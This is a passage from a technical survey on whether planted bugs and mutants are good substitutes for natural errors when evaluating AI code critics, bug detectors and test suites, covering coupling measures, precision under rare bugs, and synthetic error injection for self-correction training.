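A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The numerator is 19² = 361 however the misses are distributed, but the denominator is larger when they are concentrated in a few designs. If 19 designs each had one extra miss on the real bug, the statistic would be 361/19 = 19. If two designs had eight extra misses each, the statistic would be at most 361/131 = 2.8, which is not significant.

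Mahmud's pooled counts don't show which case is closer to the truth. Counting ten models out of twelve doesn't settle this either, because all the models reviewed the same designs. Zhu and Ranawat chose not to report *p*-values for individual cases in their study, partly because their 274 model failures came from only 112 tasks. Mahmud's result is good evidence that these 42 real bugs were harder than these 42 mutants, but weaker evidence about model bugs and mutants in general.

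### Real bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud's benchmark originally had 120 designs. A check of failing modules that differed only slightly from the reference found six with no logic error. Three of them failed because they included an instruction that delays the output in simulation. The delay was at least half a clock cycle in the test, so the output arrived too late. The other three failed because of how the simulator handles the first moment of a run.

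The reviewers usually called these six modules correct, and the benchmark counted each of those answers as a missed bug. The six modules made up 5% of the benchmark but accounted for 59 of its 118 misses. Removing them lowered the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

They had also made it look as if most reviewers missed 30–50% of the bugs written by one fine-tuned version of Qwen. All of these apparent misses came from the three modules with delays, and nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the remaining bugs. Two of the six designs also had mutants. If those two had stayed in the comparison, they could have added as many as 24 misses to the 28 on real bugs and made the gap look much larger.

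Zhu and Ranawat found that the simulator's treatment of the first clock cycle can reverse a conclusion. They compared 79 repairs that GPT-5.5 made with and without the specification. Having the specification seemed to lower GPT-5.5's success rate by 11.4 points, but when they ignored the first cycle, having the specification raised the rate by 7.6 points.

A faulty specification, which contradicted the reference solution, also led all twelve of Mahmud's reviewers to reject one correct module. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) examined several hardware benchmarks, including the one that supplied the designs for both the real bugs and the mutants. It found that roughly 5–10% of tasks were ambiguous, and that a large share of the tasks models consistently failed were flawed.

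Checks like these matter more for natural errors than for planted ones, because an injector records what it changed, while a failed test shows only that two outputs differed. Mahmud looked for false bugs after the models had answered, and only among modules that failed by a small margin. Formally verifying whether each module matches its reference would be more thorough.

### Three test sets for variable misuse

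An earlier study separates the effect of planted bugs from the effect of having too little correct code in the test. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained small models to find three kinds of bug in Python functions. The main one was *variable misuse*, in which the programmer writes the wrong variable name. In one real example, a check on `y_px` continues with `x_px` where it should use `y_px` again. For their natural reference set, they collected developers' mistakes by searching public repositories for fixes to these kinds of bug.

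They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with one randomly planted bug, and then tested it on three sets:

| Test set | Buggy functions | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| I | 336 with planted bugs | 336 |
| II | 336 with real bugs | 336 |
| III | The same 336 with real bugs | 61,539 |

The detector was nearly perfect on set I. On set II, its precision (the share of its warnings that were right) was 7 points lower, and its recall (the share of bugs it caught) was 56 points lower. On set III, its precision was only 3%. A different kind of neural network had similar drops.

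Sets I and II have the same number of correct functions, but their bugs come from different sources. Set III has the same bugs as set II and more correct code. So the planted bugs explain the fall in catch rate, and the shortage of correct code explains most of the fall in precision.

The first substitution changed the functions as well as the bugs. He and colleagues planted bugs in randomly chosen correct functions, while the real bugs were in the functions where developers had made them. If developers make more mistakes in long or complicated functions, part of the 56 points comes from the functions rather than the bugs.

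### Why rare bugs lower precision

Let π be the share of functions that have a bug, *R* the catch rate and *F* the share of correct functions that the detector wrongly flags. Its precision is

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

For a detector trained only on planted bugs, He and colleagues report a catch rate of 35.4% and a precision of 3.43% on set III. It therefore caught 119 bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, which makes *F* about 5.4%. With *R* and *F* fixed, precision depends only on how common bugs are:

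| Share of functions with a bug | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 184 (set III) | 3.4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.3% |

If one function in 2,000 were buggy, a scan of 20,000 functions would include ten bugs. The detector would catch three or four of them and raise about 1,090 false alarms. Making the planted bugs more realistic would barely improve its precision, which would be only 0.9% even if it caught every bug. For half of its warnings to be correct at its current catch rate, it could flag at most about one in 5,600 correct functions.

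The formula also explains the 7-point drop in precision between sets I and II. Both sets used the same correct functions, so the number of false alarms should not have changed. With *F* at 5.4%, a fall in catch rate from about 91% to 35% lowers precision from 94% to 87% by itself.

He and colleagues take the figure of one bug in 2,000 functions from *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (Karampatsis and Sutton, 2019), but that study counted one simple bug per 1,600 to 2,500 *lines* of Java. If functions averaged ten lines, this would be one bug per 160 to 250 functions, which is close to the ratio in set III. However, the count covers every such bug fixed over a project's history, only some of which exist at any one time. It also includes 16 types of bug, while a variable-misuse detector looks for one. The right value of π is therefore uncertain.

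The share of correct code in a test is separate from whether its planted bugs resemble real ones. Adding correct code doesn't change a critic's catch rate, but it does change its precision and any score that includes precision, such as F1. A comparison of such scores on planted and real bugs has to use the same share of correct code in both tests.

### Training on planted bugs first and real bugs second

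To improve the detector, He and colleagues trained it in two phases. The first used about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and as many correct ones. The second used only 626 functions with real bugs, among 118,888 correct ones. For comparison, they trained another version with planted bugs in place of the real ones in the second phase. The results on real bugs were as follows, with a second type of bug, the wrong operator, for comparison:

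| Training | Misuse: precision | Misuse: catch rate | Operator: precision | Operator: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Planted bugs in both phases | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted, then real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows are a substitution design applied to training data. Both second phases had the same proportion of correct code and differed only in the source of the bugs. When trained on real bugs, the detector found 46 of the 336 variable misuses, compared with 21 when trained on planted ones, and more of its warnings were right. In both cases, the large amount of correct code made the detector more selective in its warnings. For a third bug type, swapped arguments, training on real bugs raised precision from 44.2% to 73.7% but lowered the catch rate from 7.7% to 5.7%.

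Two-phase training mainly lowered the false alarm rate on correct functions, from about 5.4% to 0.04%. It didn't restore the catch rate for variable misuse, which instead fell from 35.4% to 13.7%. If one in 2,000 functions had a bug, the improved detector's precision would still be only about 14%.

Planted bugs were still necessary. A detector trained only on the 626 real misuses and the correct functions called every function correct.

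The gain on wrong operators may come partly from counting style fixes as real bugs. When the researchers checked 100 of the detector's wrong-operator warnings on new repositories, only 6 were bugs that made a program misbehave. Another 80 were poor style, such as using `!=` to compare something with Python's `None`. The detector had learned to flag these because the training data included developers' corrections of them as real bugs. The test set came from the same search as those corrections, so some of the "bugs" the detector found there were probably also poor style. For variable misuse, 50 of 100 warnings were bugs and 10 were poor style.

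Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, made a cleaner substitution that also kept the surrounding functions the same. After training a model on planted bugs, they took functions with real bugs, applied the developers' fixes, and planted random bugs in the repaired functions. Training further on these functions raised the share of real bugs the model could locate from 30.9% to 32.6%. Training on the developers' own bugs instead raised it to 44.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the real bugs rather than the functions containing them.

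Training on real bugs also lowered the model's accuracy at locating planted ones, from 84.5% to 76.0%. Richter and Wehrheim suggest that the model forgot patterns that reveal planted bugs but don't help with real ones. A high score on planted bugs can therefore partly reflect skill at spotting signs of how the bugs were inserted.

### Injectors that learn what to plant

A learned injector might plant more realistic bugs than random injection, the simplest method. He and colleagues tested *BugLab*, an injector that learns to choose bugs while a detector learns to find them. Among functions with real variable misuses, a detector trained on BugLab's bugs flagged 50.6%, compared with 36.3% for one trained on random bugs. But it pointed to the right place in only 15.5%, compared with 15.8%. It also flagged more correct functions, and precision was about 1% with either kind of training. BugLab's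 training includes no real bugs, so it doesn't favor realistic mistakes.

Later injectors learn from real bugs. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) trained a model to imitate typical human mistakes, because models that were simply asked to plant bugs often planted obvious ones. Some of GPT-4's planted bugs in DebugBench had variable values or comments that revealed the bug. The first version of the paper's injector often returned the program unchanged, but it did better when it wrote only the edit instead of the whole program.

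*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) describes injectors trained on 5,007 Python bugs that developers had left in released code. The injectors learn to turn a correct function into a faulty one without a description of the bug. To prevent them from copying a known bug, the researchers checked that the functions to be altered weren't in the training data.

Both methods learn from people's mistakes, which can be easier to collect than models' own. *Tricky²* (2026) describes collecting natural model errors on a large scale as infeasible, citing limited access to private code and poor records of which code a model wrote, so it used GPT-5 and a smaller open model to plant bugs. Collection is less of a problem for small tasks with tests. Zhu and Ranawat got their 274 natural errors by having models attempt the tasks and keeping the failures.

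### What an equal catch rate would prove

A gap in catch rates shows that two sets of errors differ for that critic, but they may differ even without a gap. GPT-4.1 had identical catch rates on Mahmud's 42 designs, missing one real bug and one mutant, but it also rejected more than 40% of the correct modules. A reviewer that calls everything buggy would catch 100% of the errors in any two sets, however different they are.

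One remedy is to count only catches with a correct explanation. Mahmud had two models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts on the main benchmark, with a third to settle disagreements. The checkers judged that 94% of the explanations named the real defect, but only 47 of Llama's 84 did. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they objected to a different piece of code that was legal.

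A critic's readiness to flag code can also hide a difference between planted and real bugs. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to reason before giving its verdict, the share of correct modules it rejected fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of real bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Mahmud didn't repeat this test on the mutants, so the catch rates for mutants and real bugs, which matched under the first prompt, might not match under the second.

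Even for a critic with few false alarms, two sets of bugs can be equally hard for different reasons. In Mahmud's full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed 5.0% of those with swapped branches and 0.8% of the others. A set containing only swapped branches would have seemed about as hard as the real bugs, which reviewers missed 5.6% of the time, even though it would have contained a single type of mistake.

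Such a match can also disappear when the critic changes. Similarly, two sets of bugs were equally hard for GPT-5 to repair, but not for GPT-4o. Using several critics with different strengths is therefore a better test than using one.

Equal catch rates also don't show that planted and real errors are equally severe. Severity was one of the differences between inserted and detected bugs in the CriticGPT study. Equal catch rates don't establish *coupling* either, which is the degree to which whatever catches a planted error also catches a real one.

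## Mutants in software testing: whether the same tests catch planted and real faults

Software testers measured coupling long before AI critics existed. They estimate how many bugs a set of tests would catch by counting how many mutants it catches. As in the hardware study, each mutant is a copy of the program with one small change. If a program contains the condition `age >= 18`, a mutant might have `age > 18` instead. A test *kills* a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. Here, a test that uses age 18 kills the mutant, but one that uses age 30 does not. The share of mutants that a set of tests kills is its *mutation score*.

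Mutants are planted errors, and the tests serve as the critic. People made the natural errors in these studies, and developers later found and fixed most of them, so the results don't directly apply to errors made by models.

### Judging a fault by the tests that catch it

The case for mutants traditionally rests on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The *coupling effect*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), is that tests that catch every simple error will also catch more complex ones.

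The coupling effect could hold even if mutants look nothing like real mistakes, because a test checks the result of running the program, not its code. If a swapped operator and a misunderstood instruction make the same tests fail, either can be used to score those tests. Testing researchers therefore mostly judge mutants by their behaviour. Gopinath and colleagues found in 2014 that mutants do look different from real faults, which typically involve more code and rarely match a mutant exactly.

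### Equal averages on one program

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real faults with mutants in Space, a program of about 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency. Space had 38 real faults that people had corrected during testing and use. The researchers made mutants by changing a constant, swapping an operator, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585. The median set caught 76% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants.

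They repeated this on seven smaller programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, as realistically as they could. Test sets caught 6 to 34 percentage points fewer of these faults than of the mutants in the same programs. The people who prepared these faults had discarded about 38% of their candidates because at least 350 tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The first filter removed easy errors, as did the check that CriticGPT's contractors ran against a critic.

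No program had both real and hand-planted faults, so Andrews and colleagues compared them indirectly. On average, 14% of the tests for Space, the program with real faults, caught a given real fault, while 3.5% of the tests for the other programs caught a given hand-planted one. The difference probably isn't due to better tests for Space, because its mutants were no easier to catch than those in the other programs.

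The matching averages on Space don't show that the same test sets did well on both kinds of fault, because the sets that killed the most mutants could have caught the fewest real faults. Namin and Kakarla later used the same program and faults and found only a weak correlation between test sets' catch rates for mutants and for real faults.

### What one extra test reveals

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested each real fault separately for coupling to mutants. They started with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes in five Java programs. After dropping faults they could not reproduce or separate from unrelated changes, they had 357 faults. For each one, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the fault. If adding that test also killed mutants that the other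 tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. They found coupling for 73% of the faults.

A new test can kill extra mutants simply because it runs code that no earlier test ran. Just and colleagues therefore separated the 480 fault-exposing tests into two groups:

| Fault-exposing tests | Number | Killed at least one new mutant | New mutants killed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
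| Ran new lines of code | 222 | 94% | 28 |
| Ran no new lines | 258 | 59% | 2 |

The second row is better evidence of coupling, since those tests killed new mutants by checking the same code more thoroughly.

The other 27% of faults, 95 in all, were not coupled to any of the mutants. The researchers thought that stronger versions of the usual rules could imitate 25 of them, and new rules another 7. In one case, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The researchers saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

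Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found similar results at Google for 1,502 bugs that developers had given high priority. They mutated the lines that each bug fix had changed, and looked for mutants that passed the old tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. About 70% of the bugs had at least one such mutant. The researchers inspected 50 of the others and found no suitable mutation rule for 23. They explain that mutants can help check whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one. Misreading the task, the most common bug in the older code models surveyed earlier, often leads to the wrong algorithm, so a simple rule is unlikely to reproduce it.

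Both studies use a lenient standard, counting a bug as coupled if its tests kill at least one mutant. If each mutant independently had only a 1% chance of being coupled to a given bug, a set of 100 mutants would include at least one coupled mutant 63% of the time. The Google study had nearly 400,000 mutants, or about 260 per bug. These mutants aren't independent, though. In more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed all of them or none, so there were far fewer separate chances than mutants.

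### Comparing test sets of the same size

A mutation score counts all mutants, including those unrelated to a given bug. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested how well this score predicts whether tests catch a real fault. They used 231 of the Java faults that Just's team had collected and 68 faults in C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random test sets of varying size and computed the correlation between a set's mutation score and whether the set caught the fault. Most of the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75.

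Larger test sets kill more mutants and also catch more faults, so size alone could produce a correlation between the two. When the researchers compared only sets of the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05–0.20.

High mutation scores were still useful. The researchers compared the highest-scoring 10% of test sets with all sets of the same size. The high-scoring sets were detectably more likely to catch 138 of the Java faults, by an average of 11 percentage points, and 59 of the C faults, by an average of 46 points. These averages leave out the faults with no detectable improvement, so they overstate the typical benefit.

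Papadakis and colleagues also compared each mutant with the fault directly, using a similarity score that is 1 when exactly the same tests catch both and 0 when no test catches both. Half the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Real faults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
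| Andrews and colleagues | 38 in one C program | Do tests catch the same share of mutants and real faults? | Yes, 75% and 76% |
| Just and colleagues | 357 in Java programs | Does a test that exposes the fault also kill new mutants? | For 73% of faults |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 at Google | Do the tests added with a bug fix kill a surviving mutant? | For about 70% of bugs |
| Papadakis and colleagues | 299 in Java and C programs | Does the mutation score predict fault detection at a fixed test-set size? | Weakly, with correlations of 0.05–0.20 |

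These results are compatible because a fault can be perfectly coupled to a few mutants even when the overall mutation score correlates only weakly with catching it. Suppose there are 500 mutants, and the only test that catches a fault is also the only test that kills two of them. Test sets that include this test then score 0.4 percentage points higher than they would without it. If half of the sets include the test, and scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between mutation score and catching the fault is only 0.10.

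Researchers also disagree about whether to hold test set size fixed. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that size is not a confounder and that researchers shouldn't manipulate it. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on the 2014 Java study. One reason to agree is that a developer who writes tests until they kill every mutant will usually end up with more tests, so holding the number fixed removes part of the benefit of using mutants. But fixing the size is reasonable if the question is whether mutants resemble real faults, because larger test sets would catch more of both even if the two had nothing in common.

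Computing time could cause the same problem for critics. Dong's critic flagged almost three times as many faulty programs when it read each one eight times. If some critics in a comparison read each answer once and others read it eight times, their scores on planted and natural errors will probably rise together whether or not the errors are alike. A fair comparison should give every critic the same computing time.

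The share of trivial and redundant mutants also affects the comparison. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, found that methods for ordering tests performed about 20% better on mutants than on real faults, but about 3% worse once trivial and redundant mutants were removed.

### Faults in deep learning

The studies so far treat a test as either catching a fault or missing it. This doesn't work well for neural networks, because training is partly random, so the same faulty program can produce a model that fails a test in one run and passes it in the next. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) therefore measured how often each test catches a fault.

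They compared two ways of planting faults in image classifiers and similar models:

- **Before training**, a tool called DeepCrime changes the training data or program, for example by giving some examples the wrong label or lowering the learning rate. The model then trains with the fault.
- **After training**, a tool called DeepMutation++ changes the finished model, for example by adding noise to its weights or removing a layer.

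For each real fault, the researchers trained the faulty program and its corrected version five times each. They made mutants from the corrected version, with five copies of each mutant. A test is a single input with a known correct answer, such as a labelled image. It kills a copy of the mutant if the corrected model paired with it classifies the input correctly and the copy does not. The input's *killing probability* is the share of the five pairs in which this happens. The researchers calculated it for the real fault in the same way.

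Let *M*(*t*) be the killing probability of test *t* for the mutant and *F*(*t*) its killing probability for the real fault. *Coupling strength* is

CS = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ *M*(*t*),

where the sums run over all tests. It is 1 if every test catches the real fault at least as often as it catches the mutant. The second measure, *intersection over union*, is

IoU = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ max(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)).

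It is 1 only if every test catches both equally often.

### Both formulas on five tests

Here is an example with invented killing probabilities:

| Test | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | **2.0** | **3.4** | **1.6** | **3.8** |

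The coupling strength is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80, and the intersection over union is 1.6 / 3.8 = 0.42. Most of what kills the mutant also reveals the real fault, but tests 4 and 5 reveal the real fault without ever killing the mutant. Someone choosing tests by how well they kill this mutant would have no reason to keep those two.

Coupling strength alone can make a nearly harmless mutant look realistic. If only test 1 killed the mutant, in one run out of five, the coupling strength would be 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, but the intersection over union would be 0.2 / 3.4 = 0.06. Coupling strength is also 1 for every mutant if all tests always catch the real fault.

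### Planting before or after training

Ahmed and colleagues took 86 real faults from four public datasets. The faults in one dataset, CleanML, are errors in training data, such as missing values, duplicates and wrong labels. The other three datasets contain mistakes in training programs, such as an unsuitable loss function. The researchers left out faults that crashed the program or that they could not reproduce in a common setup.

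For each fault, they took the median score of the mutants planted before training and compared it with the medians for two versions of planting after training. One version used the tool's default settings, and the other altered up to 100% of the weights or neurons. The last two columns give the number of faults for which planting before training had the highest median:

| Dataset | Faults | Coupling strength | Intersection over union |
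|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| **Total** | **86** | **56 (65%)** | **64 (74%)** |

The counts somewhat overstate the advantage of planting faults before training, because the researchers counted ties as wins for that approach. But it also did better on both measures in a separate test on the medians, with *p*-values below 0.001.

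Even the more realistic mutants usually failed on quite different inputs from the real fault. Typical values of intersection over union were only about 0.15 to 0.25 for rules applied before training, and below 0.20 for rules applied after it. The typical coupling strength was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the rules applied before training, and about 0.5 for the best rule applied after it. Both kinds of mutant did worse on CleanML's data errors than on program errors.

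Some of the low scores come from tests that were too easy. Seven faults scored near zero on both measures, mostly because the models made too few mistakes, or mistakes that were too similar, for the tests to distinguish between the models. In one case, the faulty and corrected models both classified every input correctly.

Timing may not be the only reason for the difference. DeepCrime's developers based its rules on studies of real faults, and its mutants might be more realistic partly for that reason. The two tools also filter mutants differently. DeepCrime discards mutants that are trivial or impossible to kill, while DeepMutation++ keeps only those above a quality threshold.

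Retraining could also inflate the overlap between real faults and mutants planted before training. The faulty program and DeepCrime's mutants are each trained anew, whereas DeepMutation++ edits a copy of the corrected model. Some inputs are so borderline that almost any new training run could change the answer. These inputs can count as killing both the real fault and a mutant planted before training, even if the two faults have nothing in common. The researchers fixed the random seeds, but a changed program can still train differently from the same seed. Retraining the corrected program with other seeds and measuring its overlap with the faulty one would show how large this effect is.

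Earlier studies found that planting faults after training is about 61 and 150 times faster than planting them before it, because this avoids a new training run for every mutant.

### Critics in place of tests

The same formulas work for critics. As an illustration, suppose that a team takes one correct program and prepares two faulty versions, one with a planted wrong operator and one with a missing input check that a model left out by itself. Five critics read each version five times. The numbers are invented:

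| Critic | Catches planted error | Catches natural error | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| E | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Average or sum** | **48%** | **48%** | **0.8** | **4.0** |

The planted and natural errors have the same average catch rate, so they match perfectly in difficulty, but the coupling strength is only 0.8 / 2.4 = 0.33 and the intersection over union is 0.8 / 4.0 = 0.20. Critics A and B are good at checking operators, while D and E are good at detecting omissions. A team that trained its critic to do well on the planted error could get one like A, which never catches the natural error.

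A catch should count only if the critic also accepts the correct version, so that critics that flag everything are excluded. Similarly, a test kills a mutant only if the corrected model handles the same input correctly.

High coupling is informative only if the critics differ in what they catch. If all five caught both errors 48% of the time, both measures would be 1, even if one error required checking arithmetic and the other required rereading the task. Coupling is also bound to be high when critics catch nearly everything. In Mahmud's hardware study, reviewers missed so few bugs of either kind that at least 94% of their catches on mutants had to be paired with a catch on the matching real bug.

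Two natural errors in the same program may also be only weakly coupled, since critics can find one and miss the other. The average coupling between pairs of natural errors is therefore a useful baseline. If it is 0.5, a planted error with a coupling strength of 0.45 is almost as good a stand-in as another natural error would be. Estimating coupling takes many different critics, because each critic serves as one test, and five tests are far fewer than the thousands of inputs that can test an image classifier.

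## Multiplication and Sudoku: how probable an injector makes a model's own mistakes

Coupling measures whether the same critics catch a planted and a natural error, but not whether an injector would ever plant the mistake a model made. Researchers can check this directly in arithmetic, because a wrong result is a single number and they can count how often the injector produces it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this for three small models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using the models' own mistakes as the natural errors.

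The researchers wanted to teach models to notice and fix their own errors while solving a problem. They trained two versions each of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. The first version saw only correct step-by-step solutions. For the second, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The second version was trained to spot and correct the wrong steps but not to produce them. The first version's mistakes are the natural reference set for the planted errors.

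### Six ways to get a sum wrong

One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. A solution multiplies the first number by each digit of the second and then adds up the results. Wu and colleagues looked through the mistakes of Qwen2.5 and a fourth model, gemma-2-2B, and wrote six rules to imitate them:

| Planted error | In additions | In other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a column that sums to 9 as 10, or the reverse, which adds or drops a carry | 50% | 0% |
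| Add a random whole number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random whole number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Replace one digit with any other digit | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with another at most 2 away | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits at random | 20% | 40% |

They chose these percentages by trying out which ones made gemma-2 most accurate after training, not by counting how often models make each mistake.

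### Coverage and exact-match probability

To compare the injector with the models, Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions from the first version of each model, each with a calculation error. They cut each solution just before the first wrong step and had the injector produce 10,000 wrong versions of that step. *Coverage*, the share of natural errors that appeared at least once among the 10,000, was 95.3% for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

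Coverage is a weak test with 10,000 draws. If the injector produces an error with probability *q*, the chance of seeing that error at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^10,000, which is 95% for *q* = 0.0003. An injector could therefore reach the reported coverage even if it planted each of the model's mistakes only three times in 10,000 draws.

Wu and colleagues also report the *exact-match probability*, which is how often the injector produces exactly the wrong step the model wrote. It was above 15% for 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's. They consider this strong evidence of a match because so many wrong results are possible.

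One of their examples shows where such high probabilities come from. The correct sum is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, and only the leftmost column adds up to 9 or 10, counting carries. The carry rule can therefore give only one wrong result. The probabilities below follow from the table of rules:

| Wrong result | Mistake | Exact-match probability | Chance of appearing in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
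| 106,252 | Extra carry in the leftmost column | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 95,252 | Forgotten carry into the thousands | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 95,152 | Two neighbouring digits wrong | 0.05% | 99% |
| 86,262 | Two separate digits wrong | 0% | 0% |

The first three results count equally toward coverage, although the injector plants the first about a thousand times as often as the third. The second is also a carrying mistake, but the carry rule can't produce it because the thousands column adds up to 16.

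For results with at least four digits, the other five rules together give any particular wrong number a probability of at most about 5%. An error with a probability above 15% is therefore almost always a carrying mistake of the kind in the first row of the rules, so about 70% of Qwen2.5's first errors were of this kind. Carry errors make up at most 21% of the planted errors, because a typical solution has four multiplications and three additions, and half of the errors planted in additions are carry errors. The total variation distance between the two mixes of error types is therefore at least about 0.49 for Qwen2.5, even though its coverage was 95.3%.

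The distance at a single step can also be large even when the exact-match probability is high. If a model always makes the same mistake in a given sum and the injector plants that mistake 15% of the time, the distance for that sum is 0.85. Even at 50%, the highest probability the carry rule allows, the distance is 0.50.

### Recognition of planted and natural errors

Wu and colleagues then tested the second version of each model on both kinds of error. They cut a solution off right after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected if the step after that was right.

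| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the share of errors that Qwen2.5 corrected fell further, from 99% to 40%. Making the models' word choice more random didn't close the gap, and neither did giving more weight to the recognition and correction steps in training.

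The training also did little to improve the models' final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but not at all for gemma-3.

Recognition fell most on Sudoku, from 94% to 8%, but Wu and colleagues measured coverage and exact matches only on multiplication. Their Sudoku injector was also much cruder. The puzzles had a 4 × 4 grid, and the model could fill a cell only if exactly one digit was possible there. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible digits. Nobody checked whether the models made these mistakes in similar proportions. Only the multiplication results, not the fall on Sudoku, are therefore relevant to the abstract's claim that training on planted errors fails "even with good synthetic coverage".

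On multiplication, Gemma-3 had better coverage than Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 had more errors with a high exact-match probability and lost far less of its ability to recognise errors. This suggests that exact-match probability is the more useful measure of match, but two models aren't enough to establish it, especially as Qwen2.5 specialises in mathematics and solved 92% of the multiplications even without planted errors.

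In this test, Wu and colleagues didn't count how often a model announced a mistake after a correct step, so some of the recognised errors may have been lucky guesses.

### The same errors in different places

An injector can match a model's overall mix of errors and still put them in the wrong places. Suppose that a model always makes a carry error when it gets an addition wrong, and always gets one digit wrong when it fails a multiplication. The injector plants both kinds of error in both kinds of step. The numbers are invented:

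| Step and error | Share of natural errors | Share of planted errors | Critic's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, carry error | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Addition, wrong digit | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Multiplication, carry error | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Multiplication, wrong digit | 50% | 25% | 20% |

Half of the errors from each source are carry errors and half are wrong digits, so comparing error types gives a distance of 0. But the critic catches 60% of the planted errors and only 20% of the natural ones. Counting combinations of step and error gives a distance of 0.50, which is large enough to allow this 40-point gap.

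If each row stands for one specific wrong number, the injector also has 100% coverage and an exact-match probability of 50% for every natural error. That is a better match than Wu and colleagues found for any of their models, but the score on planted errors would still be three times the score on natural errors.

When an injector reproduces a natural error exactly, at the same step of the same problem, the critic receives the same text either way, so it is equally likely to catch both. Any gap in catch rates between planted and natural errors must therefore come from how often each combination of step and error occurs. Exact-match probability measures only part of this, because it takes the step as given. In Wu and colleagues' training data, the planted errors fell on random steps of random problems, while Qwen2.5's own errors came mostly from the 8% of multiplications it couldn't solve.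 Wu and colleagues also tried more complicated ways of choosing where to plant errors, but these didn't improve correction.

### Training on a model's own errors

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct planted errors but not the errors they tend to make in a particular context. They think training on examples can work only if the errors closely match the model's own or the examples contain much richer information. In their view, this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. They also tried asking language models to plant more realistic errors, but the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

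Planted errors can be useful earlier in training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on data that included wrong steps, each followed immediately by its correction. This raised the model's accuracy on artificial school mathematics problems. However, accuracy can rise without the model getting better at recognizing natural errors, as happened with Qwen2.5 on Sudoku.

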